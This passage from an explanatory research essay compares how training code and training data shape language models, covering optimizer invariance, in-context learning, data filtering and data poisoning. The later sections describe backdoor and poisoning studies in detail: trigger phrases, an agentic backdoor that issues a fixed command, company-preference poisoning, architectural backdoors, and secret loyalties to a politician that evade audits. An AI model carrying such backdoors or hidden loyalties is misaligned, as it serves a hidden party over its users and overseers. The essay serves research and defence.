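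*L*(*θ*, *d*) − *L*(*θ*, *d*′) = *L*(*θ*′, *d*) − *L*(*θ*′, *d*′)

for every pair of tokens *d* and *d*′ in a new text. This is the same as requiring that the gap between the two models' losses is equal for all tokens. Since the loss is a logarithm, a constant gap means that one model's probabilities are a constant multiple of the other's.

Take two tokens from the sentence "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar", and three models.

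| Model | Probability of "is" | Probability of "Ulaanbaatar" | The two losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4% | 0.92 and 3.22 | 2.30 |
| B | 44% | 4.4% | 0.82 and 3.12 | 2.30 |
| C | 40% | 8% | 0.92 and 2.53 | 1.61 |

Models A and B have relative generalization invariance on these tokens, because B gives both a 10% higher probability than A does. Model C is better than A only at predicting the name of the city. Real models can satisfy the equation only approximately, since a probability that is already 95% can't rise by another 10%.

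To measure how close two models come, Zhang's team cut about 21 million tokens of unseen text into batches of 1,024 and averaged each model's loss on every batch. They then computed the concordance correlation between the two lists of losses, after subtracting each list's mean:

*r* = 2 Cov(*x*, *y*) / [Var(*x*) + Var(*y*)]

The score is 1 if the two models' losses differ only by a constant. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one model's losses are more spread out than the other's. If every loss were twice as far from the mean in one model as in the other, the score would be 0.8. Zhang's team used 0.95 as the threshold for approximate invariance.

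### Changing the code, then the data

They first trained GPT-style models with 124 million weights on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using six optimizers. Adam, Adam-mini and Lion adjust each weight separately, while Muon, Soap and Scion work on whole grids of weights. After 2,000 steps, every optimizer's score against Adam was above 0.95, even in the worst of ten seeds. After 10,000 steps, the Muon-trained model's loss was about 0.07 lower than the Adam-trained model's on nearly every batch, so it gave the correct tokens about 7% more probability. Changing the learning rate, momentum, warm-up or weight decay affected when the agreement appeared but didn't prevent it. The result was the same for models with 0.7 billion and 4.5 billion weights, although the team tried only Adam and Muon at those sizes.

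Changes to the architecture made little difference either. The team removed the position information, replaced it with a penalty for distance, or let each token attend only to recent ones. They also tried GELU, SiLU and squared ReLU as the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each layer. The scores still rose above 0.95. Models with different random starting weights did not agree until about 2,000 steps into training.

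Models did not agree when one was very narrow. A model that represented each token with 768 numbers agreed with one that used 384, but not with one that used 64. The smallest model could probably store common patterns but not rarer ones, which would raise its losses more on some tokens than on others.

Changing the data had a much larger effect. When one model trained on FineWeb and another on arXiv papers or source code, their score stayed below 0.95 throughout, even with the same optimizer and starting weights. When the second model trained on C4, another collection of web text, the score rose fairly high and then fell.

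There is no common scale for the size of the two changes, so it doesn't follow that data matter more than code in general. Replacing web pages with source code is about as drastic as a data change can be, while a competent developer might choose any of the six optimizers for a language model. The C4 result is a fairer comparison, because developers routinely choose between web datasets, just as they choose between optimizers. The choice of web dataset disturbed the agreement more than the choice of optimizer did.

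The invariance also explains why developers often see bumps in the same places on training curves from different optimizers. The loss changes from one step to the next partly because the weights have improved and partly because the new batch is easier or harder than the last. Zhang's team found that the second effect is about 50 times as large as the first. If the same batches are hard for two models, their curves will rise and fall together.

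### Are some tokens simply harder to predict?

Any good model will predict "the" after "in spite of" more easily than the surname of a minor character. The same tokens could therefore be hard to predict for two models that haven't learned anything else in common.

Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation. They trained models on single examples and got the loss on each down to about 0.001, compared with an average of about 3.4 to 3.5 in ordinary training. They conclude that less than 1% of the loss comes from difficulty that is independent of the model. But the test doesn't support that conclusion, because a network can memorize even unpredictable data, such as the result of a coin toss. Measuring that difficulty requires knowing how well a model could predict a token before seeing it. Much of the agreement may still come from the unpredictability of the text itself.

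In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that three simple measures explain up to 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities that language models give to words. The measures are how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to that of its context. All three describe the text, which is further reason to expect different learners trained on the same text to make similar predictions.

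The same researchers trained a transformer and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, which process text with a state of fixed size. The models had between 130 million and 169 million weights and were all trained on the same passages in the same order. From step 80 onward, their log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93, both between seeds and between architectures. Since 0.93² is about 0.86, as much as 14% of the variation may not be shared between two models. In all three architectures, predictions first resembled word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer sequences.

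For most words in ordinary text, a well-trained model's predictions depend largely on the text and little on the usual choices of code. Shared difficulty makes a high score less impressive, but it doesn't make code more important.

### Similar predictions from different weights

The models that Zhang's team compared were quite different internally. The team measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. All the models started from the same weights, so their similarity began at 1. By the time they reached a validation loss of about 3.59, similarity to the weights of the Adam-trained model had fallen to 0.53 for Adam-mini, 0.47 for Lion, 0.38 for Muon and 0.26 for Soap. The models' activations also became less similar during training.

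The optimizers therefore followed different paths, rather than the same path at different speeds. The weights and activations had also moved far from where they started, which rules out lazy training. However, cosine similarity can be low even when two networks do the same thing, because they can compute the same features but store them in different places.

The internal differences may matter after pretraining. In the comparisons of Muon and AdamW, models with nearly the same pretraining loss responded differently to fine-tuning.

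Zhang and colleagues also proved that exact invariance is possible with very different weights. They studied a two-layer linear network trained with gradient descent, sign descent or a simplified Muon. Under certain conditions, all three optimizers give the same difference in loss between any two inputs of equal length, even though their weights become nearly perpendicular to one another. One condition is that the training inputs cover every direction equally. The café receipt breaks this condition because it contains only one order, and each optimizer produced a different price for a coffee.

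If this carries over to language models, training code should matter most for inputs that the training data barely cover. The experiments fit this prediction. Models trained on web pages agreed less on arXiv papers and source code than on web text, though their agreement generally grew with training. They showed no clear agreement on random strings of tokens.

### From one text to another

*LLMs on the Line*, by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, compares code and data in another way. At many points during training, the researchers recorded a model's loss on ordinary text and its loss on a set of test questions, counting only the tokens of the correct answers. Plotted against each other, these points form a curve:

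*L*ᵧ ≈ *K*(*L*ₓ − *E*ₓ)^*κ* + *E*ᵧ

*L*ₓ is the loss on the text and *L*ᵧ is the loss on the questions. *E*ₓ and *E*ᵧ are estimates of the lowest text and question losses that models trained on that dataset could reach, and *K* and *κ* are fitted constants. A change that only makes training more efficient moves a model further along the same curve, while a change that affects how learning one text carries over to another puts the model on a different curve.

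In a comparison of more than 6,000 saved models, changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Even deleting duplicate documents from one dataset moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect. Model size, context length and learning rate had almost none, and replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba made very little difference.

The team's own models, with about 420 million weights and 8 billion training tokens, illustrate this on particular tests. Lower numbers are better.

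| Training data | Architecture | Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.01 | 3.94 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.02 | 3.96 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 |

FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, and models trained on it had by far the lowest loss on exam questions. Models trained on C4 were better at everyday scenes and physical common sense. A developer could have guessed the direction of these differences from a description of the dataset. For Mamba, switching from C4 to FineWeb-Edu changed the loss on exam questions by 2.90, while the largest change from switching architecture was 0.29.

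The study is less informative about optimizers because it compared only Adam and AdamW, and the researchers left out the Adam runs after most failed to converge. Zhang's experiments provide much of the missing evidence. Some evidence also suggests that unusual code can move the curves. Some publicly available models that share weights between their first and last layers fell on a different curve, though the researchers didn't test whether the sharing was the cause. They also cite earlier work in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relationship between a model's loss and its accuracy.

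### What average losses can hide

Average loss over many tokens barely changes when two models differ on only a few of them. Suppose one token in a batch of 1,024 is a rare fact, and one model gives it 20 times as much probability as another. That model's loss on the token is lower by log 20, or about 3, but this lowers its average loss on the batch by only 0.003, far less than the overall gap of 0.07 between Adam and Muon. Zhang's team repeated their analysis on single tokens and still found agreement, but rare facts make up so few tokens that they would hardly affect that score either. Muon's advantage on rare facts is therefore compatible with nearly even improvement on ordinary text.

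*LLMs on the Line* is open to the same objection. *MesaNet* (2025) warns that averages can hide differences between model families with different inductive biases, and recommends comparing losses at each position in a text.

Li and Merrill compared three models with a billion weights each, all trained on the same mixture of data. Late in training, a transformer and a purely recurrent network had roughly equal average losses, but only because their differences on particular kinds of tokens canceled out. On tokens that completed a repeated phrase of five tokens, the recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher, meaning it gave the correct token 10% to 18% less probability. It did better than the transformer on nouns, verbs and other content words that didn't complete a repeated phrase. These differences match what the theory of the two architectures predicts.

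Zhang's architectural changes were comparatively mild, since every model was a transformer. The comparison of Llama with Mamba covers a wider range of architectures, but it uses only average losses on whole datasets. Together, the studies support the claim that common architectures make similar predictions on typical text, but not that they have the same abilities. The architectures clearly differ in their ability to copy from the prompt.

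Equal losses on typical text also say little about unusual tests, as the wide spread in accuracy among Yang and Park's transformers showed.

### When data are scarce

In a study of vision models and brain recordings, Gokce and colleagues found that architecture matters most when there is little training data. CORnet-S, a recurrent network based on the brain's visual system, was one of the best models after a small amount of pretraining. Vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images, did badly at that stage, but they caught up with more pretraining, and some overtook CORnet-S.

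Brain prediction is an unusual test, but Brehmer's physics models followed the same pattern, and inductive bias does have more influence on what a model learns when the dataset is small.

Language models train on trillions of tokens, but those tokens can include very little about a particular subject, such as a language that appears in only a few hundred documents. Architecture matters less when data is plentiful, so code may have more influence over what a model does with these scarce subjects than the model's overall loss suggests, though none of these studies tested this directly.

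### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is the ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. For example, a model given three made-up words and their translations in a prompt may use them correctly in its next sentence. Developers didn't write this ability into the transformer or the loss function, and early studies examined whether it came from the architecture or the data.

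Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of both code and data in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Each training sequence contained eight pictures of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth picture that the network had to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize it. In some sequences, called "bursty", the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy its label instead. A second character also appeared three times, so choosing the most common label wouldn't work. The test used two new characters with randomly assigned labels, which made memorized labels useless.

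Transformers learned in context only if the data had both enough bursty sequences and many different characters. Networks that became better at learning from the prompt usually became worse at remembering labels. They could do both if a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies about as skewed as those of words in natural languages. Recurrent networks trained on the same data didn't learn in context at all.

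This last finding was too strong. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) repeated the experiment with thirteen architectures and 1,512 training runs in *Is attention required for ICL?* Recurrent networks usually memorized the labels, but in their best runs they learned in context. Architecture still affected how readily this happened. When half of the sequences were bursty, networks with Llama 2's design strongly favored in-context learning, whereas those with GPT-2's design needed a higher proportion of bursty sequences. None of the thirteen architectures learned in context when no sequences were bursty.

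The number of different tasks in the data matters too. Suppose a network trains on prompts that use only two rules, "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5". A new prompt says that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6, and asks about 3. A network that has memorized the two rules will average them, giving each a weight of

exp(−*S* / 2*σ*²)

where *S* is the rule's sum of squared errors on the examples and *σ*² is the amount of noise in the data. With *σ*² = 0.25, the weights are *e*⁻¹⁰ for "multiply by 2" and *e*⁻⁴⁰ for "multiply by 5". The network puts practically all its trust in the first rule and answers 6. A network that has learned a general method called ridge regression will estimate the multiplier from the examples instead, as

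Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + *σ*²) = 15 / 5.25 ≈ 2.86

and answer about 8.6, which is close to the correct 9.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a larger version of this problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each rule consisted of eight numbers, and each prompt had up to 16 examples. With few rules in the training data, the transformer behaved like the memorizing network. The behavior changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. More training on the same rules made the transformer more like the memorizing network below this threshold, but more like ridge regression above it, so it could handle rules it had never seen.

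Memorizing would have given the lowest possible training loss on both sides of the threshold, so the data and the loss function can't explain the general solution by themselves. Something in the architecture or the optimizer must have favored it. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while more or wider layers raised it. If the number of rules were near the threshold, changing only the code could determine whether the network generalizes, though the data would still have to contain the rules.

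Later work mostly supports the threshold but questions whether the ability lasts. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the threshold also exists when the training tasks have a shared structure, and that it doesn't depend on which tasks are in the test. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies sequences of words drawn from *D* topics, each with its own probabilities for *K* words. A model can predict the next word by counting the words so far and adding one to each count, which works for any topic, or it can learn the particular topics. After training on *N* sequences of *T* words, the second solution has an excess loss of about

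*DK* / (2*NT*)

With 100 topics, 1,000 words and 10 million words of training text, this is 0.005. When there are enough topics, the general solution appears first and lasts for a while before the specialized one replaces it. Chan's team also saw in-context learning fade in some of their runs. The number of training steps, which is part of the code, can therefore affect whether the finished model can learn in context.

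*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that training data with a heavier tail of unusual tasks helps a model recognize which task a prompt calls for, but makes it generalize worse when there isn't much of that data.

### When copying appears in language models

Real text is messier than these tasks, but researchers can watch one component of in-context learning, the induction head, develop in language models. An induction head is a part of the attention mechanism that copies earlier patterns. If a prompt contains "Ada Okafor" and later "Ada", the head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

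Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied when these heads form in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. The number of training steps before they appear is approximately

*U* = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62)

where *B* is the number of passages in a batch and *C* is the number of tokens in a passage. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch reduces it to about 2,200 steps, although the model then needs more text in total. The formula fits models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and the size of the model has no significant effect.

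Whether the heads form at all also depends on the text. The researchers varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping batch size and passage length the same. Raising the share made the heads stronger but didn't significantly change when they appeared. The heads didn't form when only 30% of passages had a repeated pair, or when passages were 16 tokens or shorter, which leaves little room for repetition. A developer can therefore control quite accurately when this ability appears by changing two settings, but only if the text contains enough repetition.

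### Choosing what a model knows

Copying is a general procedure that many datasets can teach, but a fact such as the capital of Mongolia has to come from text that contains it. How the text presents the fact also matters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained models on artificial facts embedded in varying contexts. The models eventually recalled every fact perfectly in familiar contexts, regardless of how much the contexts varied. In unfamiliar contexts, recall could fail if the training contexts had been too uniform, depending on how those contexts were built. In short training runs, moderate variety worked best because too much slowed learning.

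Developers can also predict some of the effects of changing a dataset. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, with a standard recipe for each of 14 model sizes. Some of the datasets were versions of the same collection with the computer code, the mathematics or the Reddit posts removed. Rankings of the datasets based on models with only 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better model with a billion weights in about 80% of cases. Developers can therefore choose data by experimenting on small models first, though the predictions concern average scores on multiple-choice tests, not particular facts.

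Filtering gives more specific control. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models without knowledge useful for making biological weapons. They used a list of telltale terms and a trained classifier to remove documents on the subject from the pretraining data, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The knowledge was also hard to restore by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, far harder than in models whose developers had tried to suppress it after pretraining.

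This is targeting in the full sense, since the researchers chose in advance to keep the models from learning about biological weapons. They did it by filtering the data, and a filter counts as data even when it is part of the training program. Developers can remove or add other subjects the same way, including text about AI itself. Changing the optimizer or architecture could not have singled out biological weapons like this, because nothing in an update rule or an attention layer refers to a subject.

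However, the filtered models could still use the information missing from their weights when a prompt supplied it, as a search tool might.

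## What does poisoned data do that altered code does not?

Filtering pretraining data can keep a subject out of a model, and planting documents in the data, which security researchers call data poisoning, can put something in. Researchers have also studied attackers who can change only the training program. Because each experiment limits the attacker to either the data or the code, the two kinds of study give fairly direct evidence of what each can put into a model. Most of these studies concern triggered backdoors.

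### A few hundred documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor didn't form with 100 documents, but it formed at every model size with 250, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

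Surprisingly, the number of poisoned documents needed didn't grow with the model. Larger models trained on more text, about 20 tokens per weight in the main comparison, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data. If that were true, and 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would need about 5,400.

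One plausible reason is that clean text hardly ever contradicts a backdoor. If 250 documents gave Lyon as the capital of France, thousands of others would give Paris, and the model would learn to answer Paris. But no clean document contains the trigger, so adding more of them does little to change what the model writes after the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

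In another experiment, however, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German in response to a trigger. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples the attack needed also changed little when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can even learn a secret response that never appears in its training text, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned.

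Souly's team didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that operate a computer's command line. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset of 100 billion tokens and used only clean data afterward. The trigger was a certain kind of file path, and the intended response was a fixed command. They gave each model 32 attempts at every request containing the trigger and counted a success if it issued the command at least once.

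| Weights | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

Models with no poison in their training data never issued the command. The backdoor also worked with file paths that weren't in the poisoned documents, so the models had generalized the trigger a little. But when the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

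Hu's main experiments used far more poison than Souly's, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the amount to about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still issued the command for some requests. The result shows that a backdoor can survive clean post-training, but it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to create a reliable one.

### A preference without a trigger

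A preference that needs no trigger is closer to a general disposition. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favor one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text and 40 short passages that favored one company for reasons such as safety or cost. They repeated the passages until these made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. They then tested whether each model gave 20 new passages of the same kind a higher probability than the same passages with the company names swapped.

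After pretraining, the poison had clearly shifted the models' preferences, and with enough poison the shift was about the same at every model size. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, but the larger ones kept less than 15%.

In Hu's experiments, by contrast, the backdoor was strongest in the largest model. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different post-training and measured different things, but the difference makes sense. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations directly changes how a model behaves in such conversations, which is where a general preference would have its effect. It does little to a response that depends on a trigger the conversations never contain.

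### Altered code on clean data

Researchers have also planted backdoors by changing only the code, although in smaller models. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered the training code that computes the loss. The dataset was clean, and they didn't need to see it or the finished model. The resulting image classifier labeled 99% of images that contained a small pattern of pixels as "hen", while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 65.3%. A film review classifier learned to rate 98% of reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive.

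The code had to supply these responses because the dataset didn't teach them. During training, it made altered copies of the real examples and gave them new labels. A person wrote these alterations as fixed rules, so this is a case of code targeting a behavior. But the code supplied little content, just a pattern and a label. The hen came partly from the data, because the code specified only label number 8, which meant "hen" in this dataset. In a dataset of handwritten digits, the same line of code might have made the pattern mean "eight".

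Two of their other experiments show how much behavior a rule can specify. In one, a network read two-digit numbers, and a trigger made it add the digits, so that 73 gave 10. The network's sums were correct about 95% of the time. The code needed only the formula for adding two digits to specify the behavior for every two-digit number.

In the other experiment, a network counted the faces in a photograph, and a trigger made it identify which of four people was present. No short formula can recognize a person from pixels, so the code had to read information attached to the photographs or run another trained classifier to produce the right labels. The network reached 62% accuracy, but the information it used to recognize the four people came from data.

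In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues changed which examples the network received at each step, without altering the loss or the examples themselves. To see why order matters, suppose a weight starts at 4 and each example moves it halfway to a target. If the first target is 0 and the second is 10, the weight goes to 2 and then to 6. In the opposite order, it goes to 7 and then to 3.5. Smaller steps reduce the difference because, in the formula for a full pass through the data, order first appears in a term multiplied by the square of the learning rate.

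Reordering whole batches lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to about 79%, but hardly affected a classifier of news articles. It did general damage without teaching the network a specific behavior. To plant a backdoor, the program had to select real images whose combined gradient resembled that of altered images. The backdoor then worked 91% of the time if the program could inspect the model during training and 68% if it couldn't, compared with 99% when the altered images were in the dataset. Although the network trained only on real images, the program needed altered images to guide its selection, so the selection counts as data.

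Backdoors last longest when they are built into the architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a detector for a small checkerboard into an image network. When the checkerboard was present, the detector disrupted the network's later activations, and accuracy on a test with ten classes fell from 80% to 10%, the same as guessing. The researchers then replaced all the weights with random ones and retrained the network on photographs of faces. This removed backdoors that poisoned data had put in the weights, but the architectural backdoor still worked.

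The designers of these durable backdoors could cause errors but couldn't choose a particular wrong answer, because they couldn't know what weights the network would have after retraining. In some versions, training produced weights that canceled the detector's effect. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of later work, describes such backdoors as trigger logic built into the network's operations. A programmer can write that logic for a checkerboard, whose pixels are known in advance, but nobody knows how to write it for "a request that would hurt this politician's rivals".

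### From a trigger to a loyalty

A fixed trigger makes generalization easy because the trigger and the response are the same in training and in use, so nearly every case the attacker cares about closely resembles a training example. Generalization is harder for a loyalty, which has to work in situations that no example covered, and many other dispositions would fit the same examples. For instance, a model trained on conversations in which it praises a senator's farm policy might learn to favor the senator, the senator's party, or farmers, or to say whatever the user seems to want to hear.

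Kwon, whose forum post distinguished secret loyalties from standard backdoors, argued in 2026 that instilling a loyalty probably takes more poisoned data than instilling a backdoor. A reader objected that a large model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party are, what they want and how a secret supporter would behave, so a short prompt is enough to make it play the part. Kwon agreed that the model has this knowledge but replied that knowing a party's interests doesn't dispose a model to serve them. A biographer of Napoleon, for example, can know his aims without sharing them. Poisoned data would have to create the disposition without a prompt asking for it. The reader still expected this to take little data, since models have been trained on so many examples of people with hidden agendas.

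In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence of devotion to a politician. After fewer than 900 examples, it did so every time. They used the same method to train a narrow loyalty, in which the model encouraged extreme acts that would benefit the politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. This took about 60,000 conversations and worked in about 70% of test cases, though it was less reliable in conversations unlike those in training.

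The comparison isn't exact, because many of the 60,000 conversations taught the model when to refuse. But it supports Kwon's view that a disposition is harder to instill than a fixed response, even when the disposition is limited to one politician and one kind of user.

| Property | What the attacker changed | Information supplied | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Data | 250 documents | One trigger, one kind of output |
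| The label "hen" for a pattern | Loss code | A pattern and a label | One trigger, one response |
| Errors when a checkerboard is present | Architecture | A pattern | One trigger, no choice of response |
| Preference for a company | Data | 40 short passages, repeated | Comparisons with one rival |
| Narrow loyalty to a politician | Data | About 60,000 conversations | One kind of conversation, in many wordings |
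| General loyalty | Not yet demonstrated | Unknown | Any situation that affects the party's interests |

The last row is still an open question. The forum post *a research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. Early work has produced narrow loyalties, but it isn't known whether current methods can produce broad ones. *AI Integrity* (2026) expresses doubt about poisoned pretraining data in particular, because a sophisticated loyalty may require more precise changes than this indirect method can make.

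Two cases make it harder to assume that a loyalty would need a huge amount of data. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* quotes a study in which a model learned to give outdated names for birds and then behaved as if it were the 19th century, even citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. Narrow data can evidently have broad effects when they fit something the model already knows about. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which xAI called unintended and attributed to the model's knowledge of its own origins. Neither case, though, involved a model working out how to advance somebody's interests across many situations.

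Much less is known about what altered code could do to a large language model. The experiments on loss, data order and architecture used image networks and fairly small text classifiers, and none was designed to create a broad disposition. To create one, altered loss code would need a way to identify which responses served the chosen party. If it used a trained model or a list of examples for this, the content of the disposition would again come from data.

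Training code might also affect how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Souly's pretraining experiments varied the number of poisoned documents, the amount of clean text and the size of the model, but didn't compare optimizers. A backdoor is a rare association, and Muon learns rare associations better than Adam or SGD does. Switching to Muon might reduce the number of poisoned documents required, although the trigger and the response would still come from the data.

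## Can a model be given particular values without data that express them?

A developer who wants to make a model honest by changing only the training code has the same problem as an attacker who wants to make it loyal, because the code needs some way to identify the right answers. A dataset can convey honesty through examples, but if it contains none, the code has to specify honesty in some other way, and there are good reasons to doubt that it can.

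### Referring to a concept that doesn't exist yet

Suppose a developer adds a term to the loss function that penalizes a model for stating something it doesn't believe. To compute the penalty, the program has to read the model's beliefs from its activations. When training starts, the weights are random and no activations represent beliefs. Some may well represent beliefs after training, but the developer can't know in advance which ones.

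If we swap two neurons in a hidden layer along with all their connections, the network computes the same function. Programs normally draw every neuron's starting weights from the same distribution, and the usual optimizers treat all neurons in a layer alike. So if a concept ends up in one of a layer's 4,000 neurons, it is equally likely to be in any of them. Networks often spread a concept over many neurons, which makes its location even harder to guess.

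The developer could train the model once, find the right neuron and write its number into the code for a second run. But that number would come from a trained model, so it would count as data. It would also be useful only if the second run closely reproduced the first, and even changing the number of GPUs can prevent that.

Code can easily refer to things that exist before training, such as the length of a reply or the tokens in it. A developer can penalize replies of more than 200 words or replies that contain a particular insult. But whether a reply such as "The shop closes at six" is honest depends on what the speaker knows about the shop, rather than on the reply's length or vocabulary.

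A similar argument applies to preferences. Suppose "Boeing" and "Airbus" are single tokens, and somebody swaps them everywhere in a dataset. If the training code treats all tokens alike, training on the swapped dataset produces the same range of models as before, with the two names exchanged. Any optimizer that made the model prefer Boeing on the original data would make it prefer Airbus on the swapped data. If the original text treated the companies identically, models trained with different seeds would favor each equally often.

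A line of code that raises the score of the token "Boeing" would break this symmetry, but it would also make the model write the name more often in reports of plane crashes. The argument doesn't cover every disposition. Code can target a tendency to write short replies or make cautious estimates, because these can be defined without any learned concept.

### The genome and the fear of death

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) makes a parallel argument about people. Turner first imagines a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The developer might plan to count the trees in the AI's internal model of the world, but that model doesn't exist before training, and nobody knows how it will encode trees.

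The genome has the same limitation. The cortex, which probably contains most of what a person knows about the world, seems to start with random connections. Children have to learn what death is, and the neurons involved probably differ from one child to another. The genome therefore can't specify a connection between those neurons and fear. Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about power, family, status and infidelity, and concludes that genes must produce most human values indirectly, through fairly simple mechanisms.

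Turner argues against the idea that learning puts each concept in roughly the same place in everyone, where a fixed circuit could find it. Turner says the brains of people born blind are organized very differently, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, yet they still care about other people. Turner once put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events of this kind at 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

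Genes can still affect values. Turner accepts that the genome helps shape every concept in the adult brain, just as training code and data together shape a network. Genes can also make connections to sensory cells whose locations are predictable, such as those in the retina. For example, genes could connect a crude detector of cute faces to those cells and to a feeling of reward.

### How crude circuits can attach to learned concepts

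Several commenters on Turner's post thought this exception was larger than it looked. One pointed out that animals had circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex. The cortex then learned to predict the bodily states that these circuits control, so merely thinking about a threatening stranger can set off a physical fear response. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed these older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts.

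Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, uses goslings to illustrate how such a connection could form. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling imprints on an object it sees, usually its mother, and follows it from then on. Byrnes suggests that a simple innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like. Whenever it responds, it trains a second circuit to recognize what the gosling is looking at. When this period ends, the second circuit stops learning. Its output travels along a fixed connection, so innate wiring can use it to reward the gosling for staying close to the object.

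In this account, the genes don't need to specify what the mother looks like or where the brain stores her appearance. But goslings can also imprint on boots and boxes. Byrnes presents the mechanism as plausible rather than established.

In a later post, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes extends the idea to things that aren't in view. An innate detector for skittering shapes causes alarm, and another part of the brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany the alarm. Eventually, hearing that there's a spider behind you is enough to cause alarm, because the innate reaction has become attached to the learned concept of a spider.

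Turner and his critics seem to disagree partly about what counts as access. Both sides accept that crude innate signals combine with experience to produce more specific values. In a comparison with network training, the gosling's detector corresponds to code and its surroundings to data. The detector makes the gosling follow a large object it saw at the right time, but the surroundings determine whether that object is a goose or a boot.

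### Innate behavior and the genomic bottleneck

Innate behavior can be much more complex than detecting moving shapes. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. If a genome can specify how an animal digs without experience of burrows, perhaps a program could specify how a model behaves without examples of that behavior.

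The genome is far too small to list every connection in a large brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, while a list of the connections in the cortex would need at least 10¹⁵. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for wiring the brain. Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck.

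Shuvaev's team used a small "genome" network with about 2,000 weights to generate the roughly 600,000 starting weights of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits. The larger network was right 94% of the time before any further training, compared with 10% for random starting weights and about 98% after full training.

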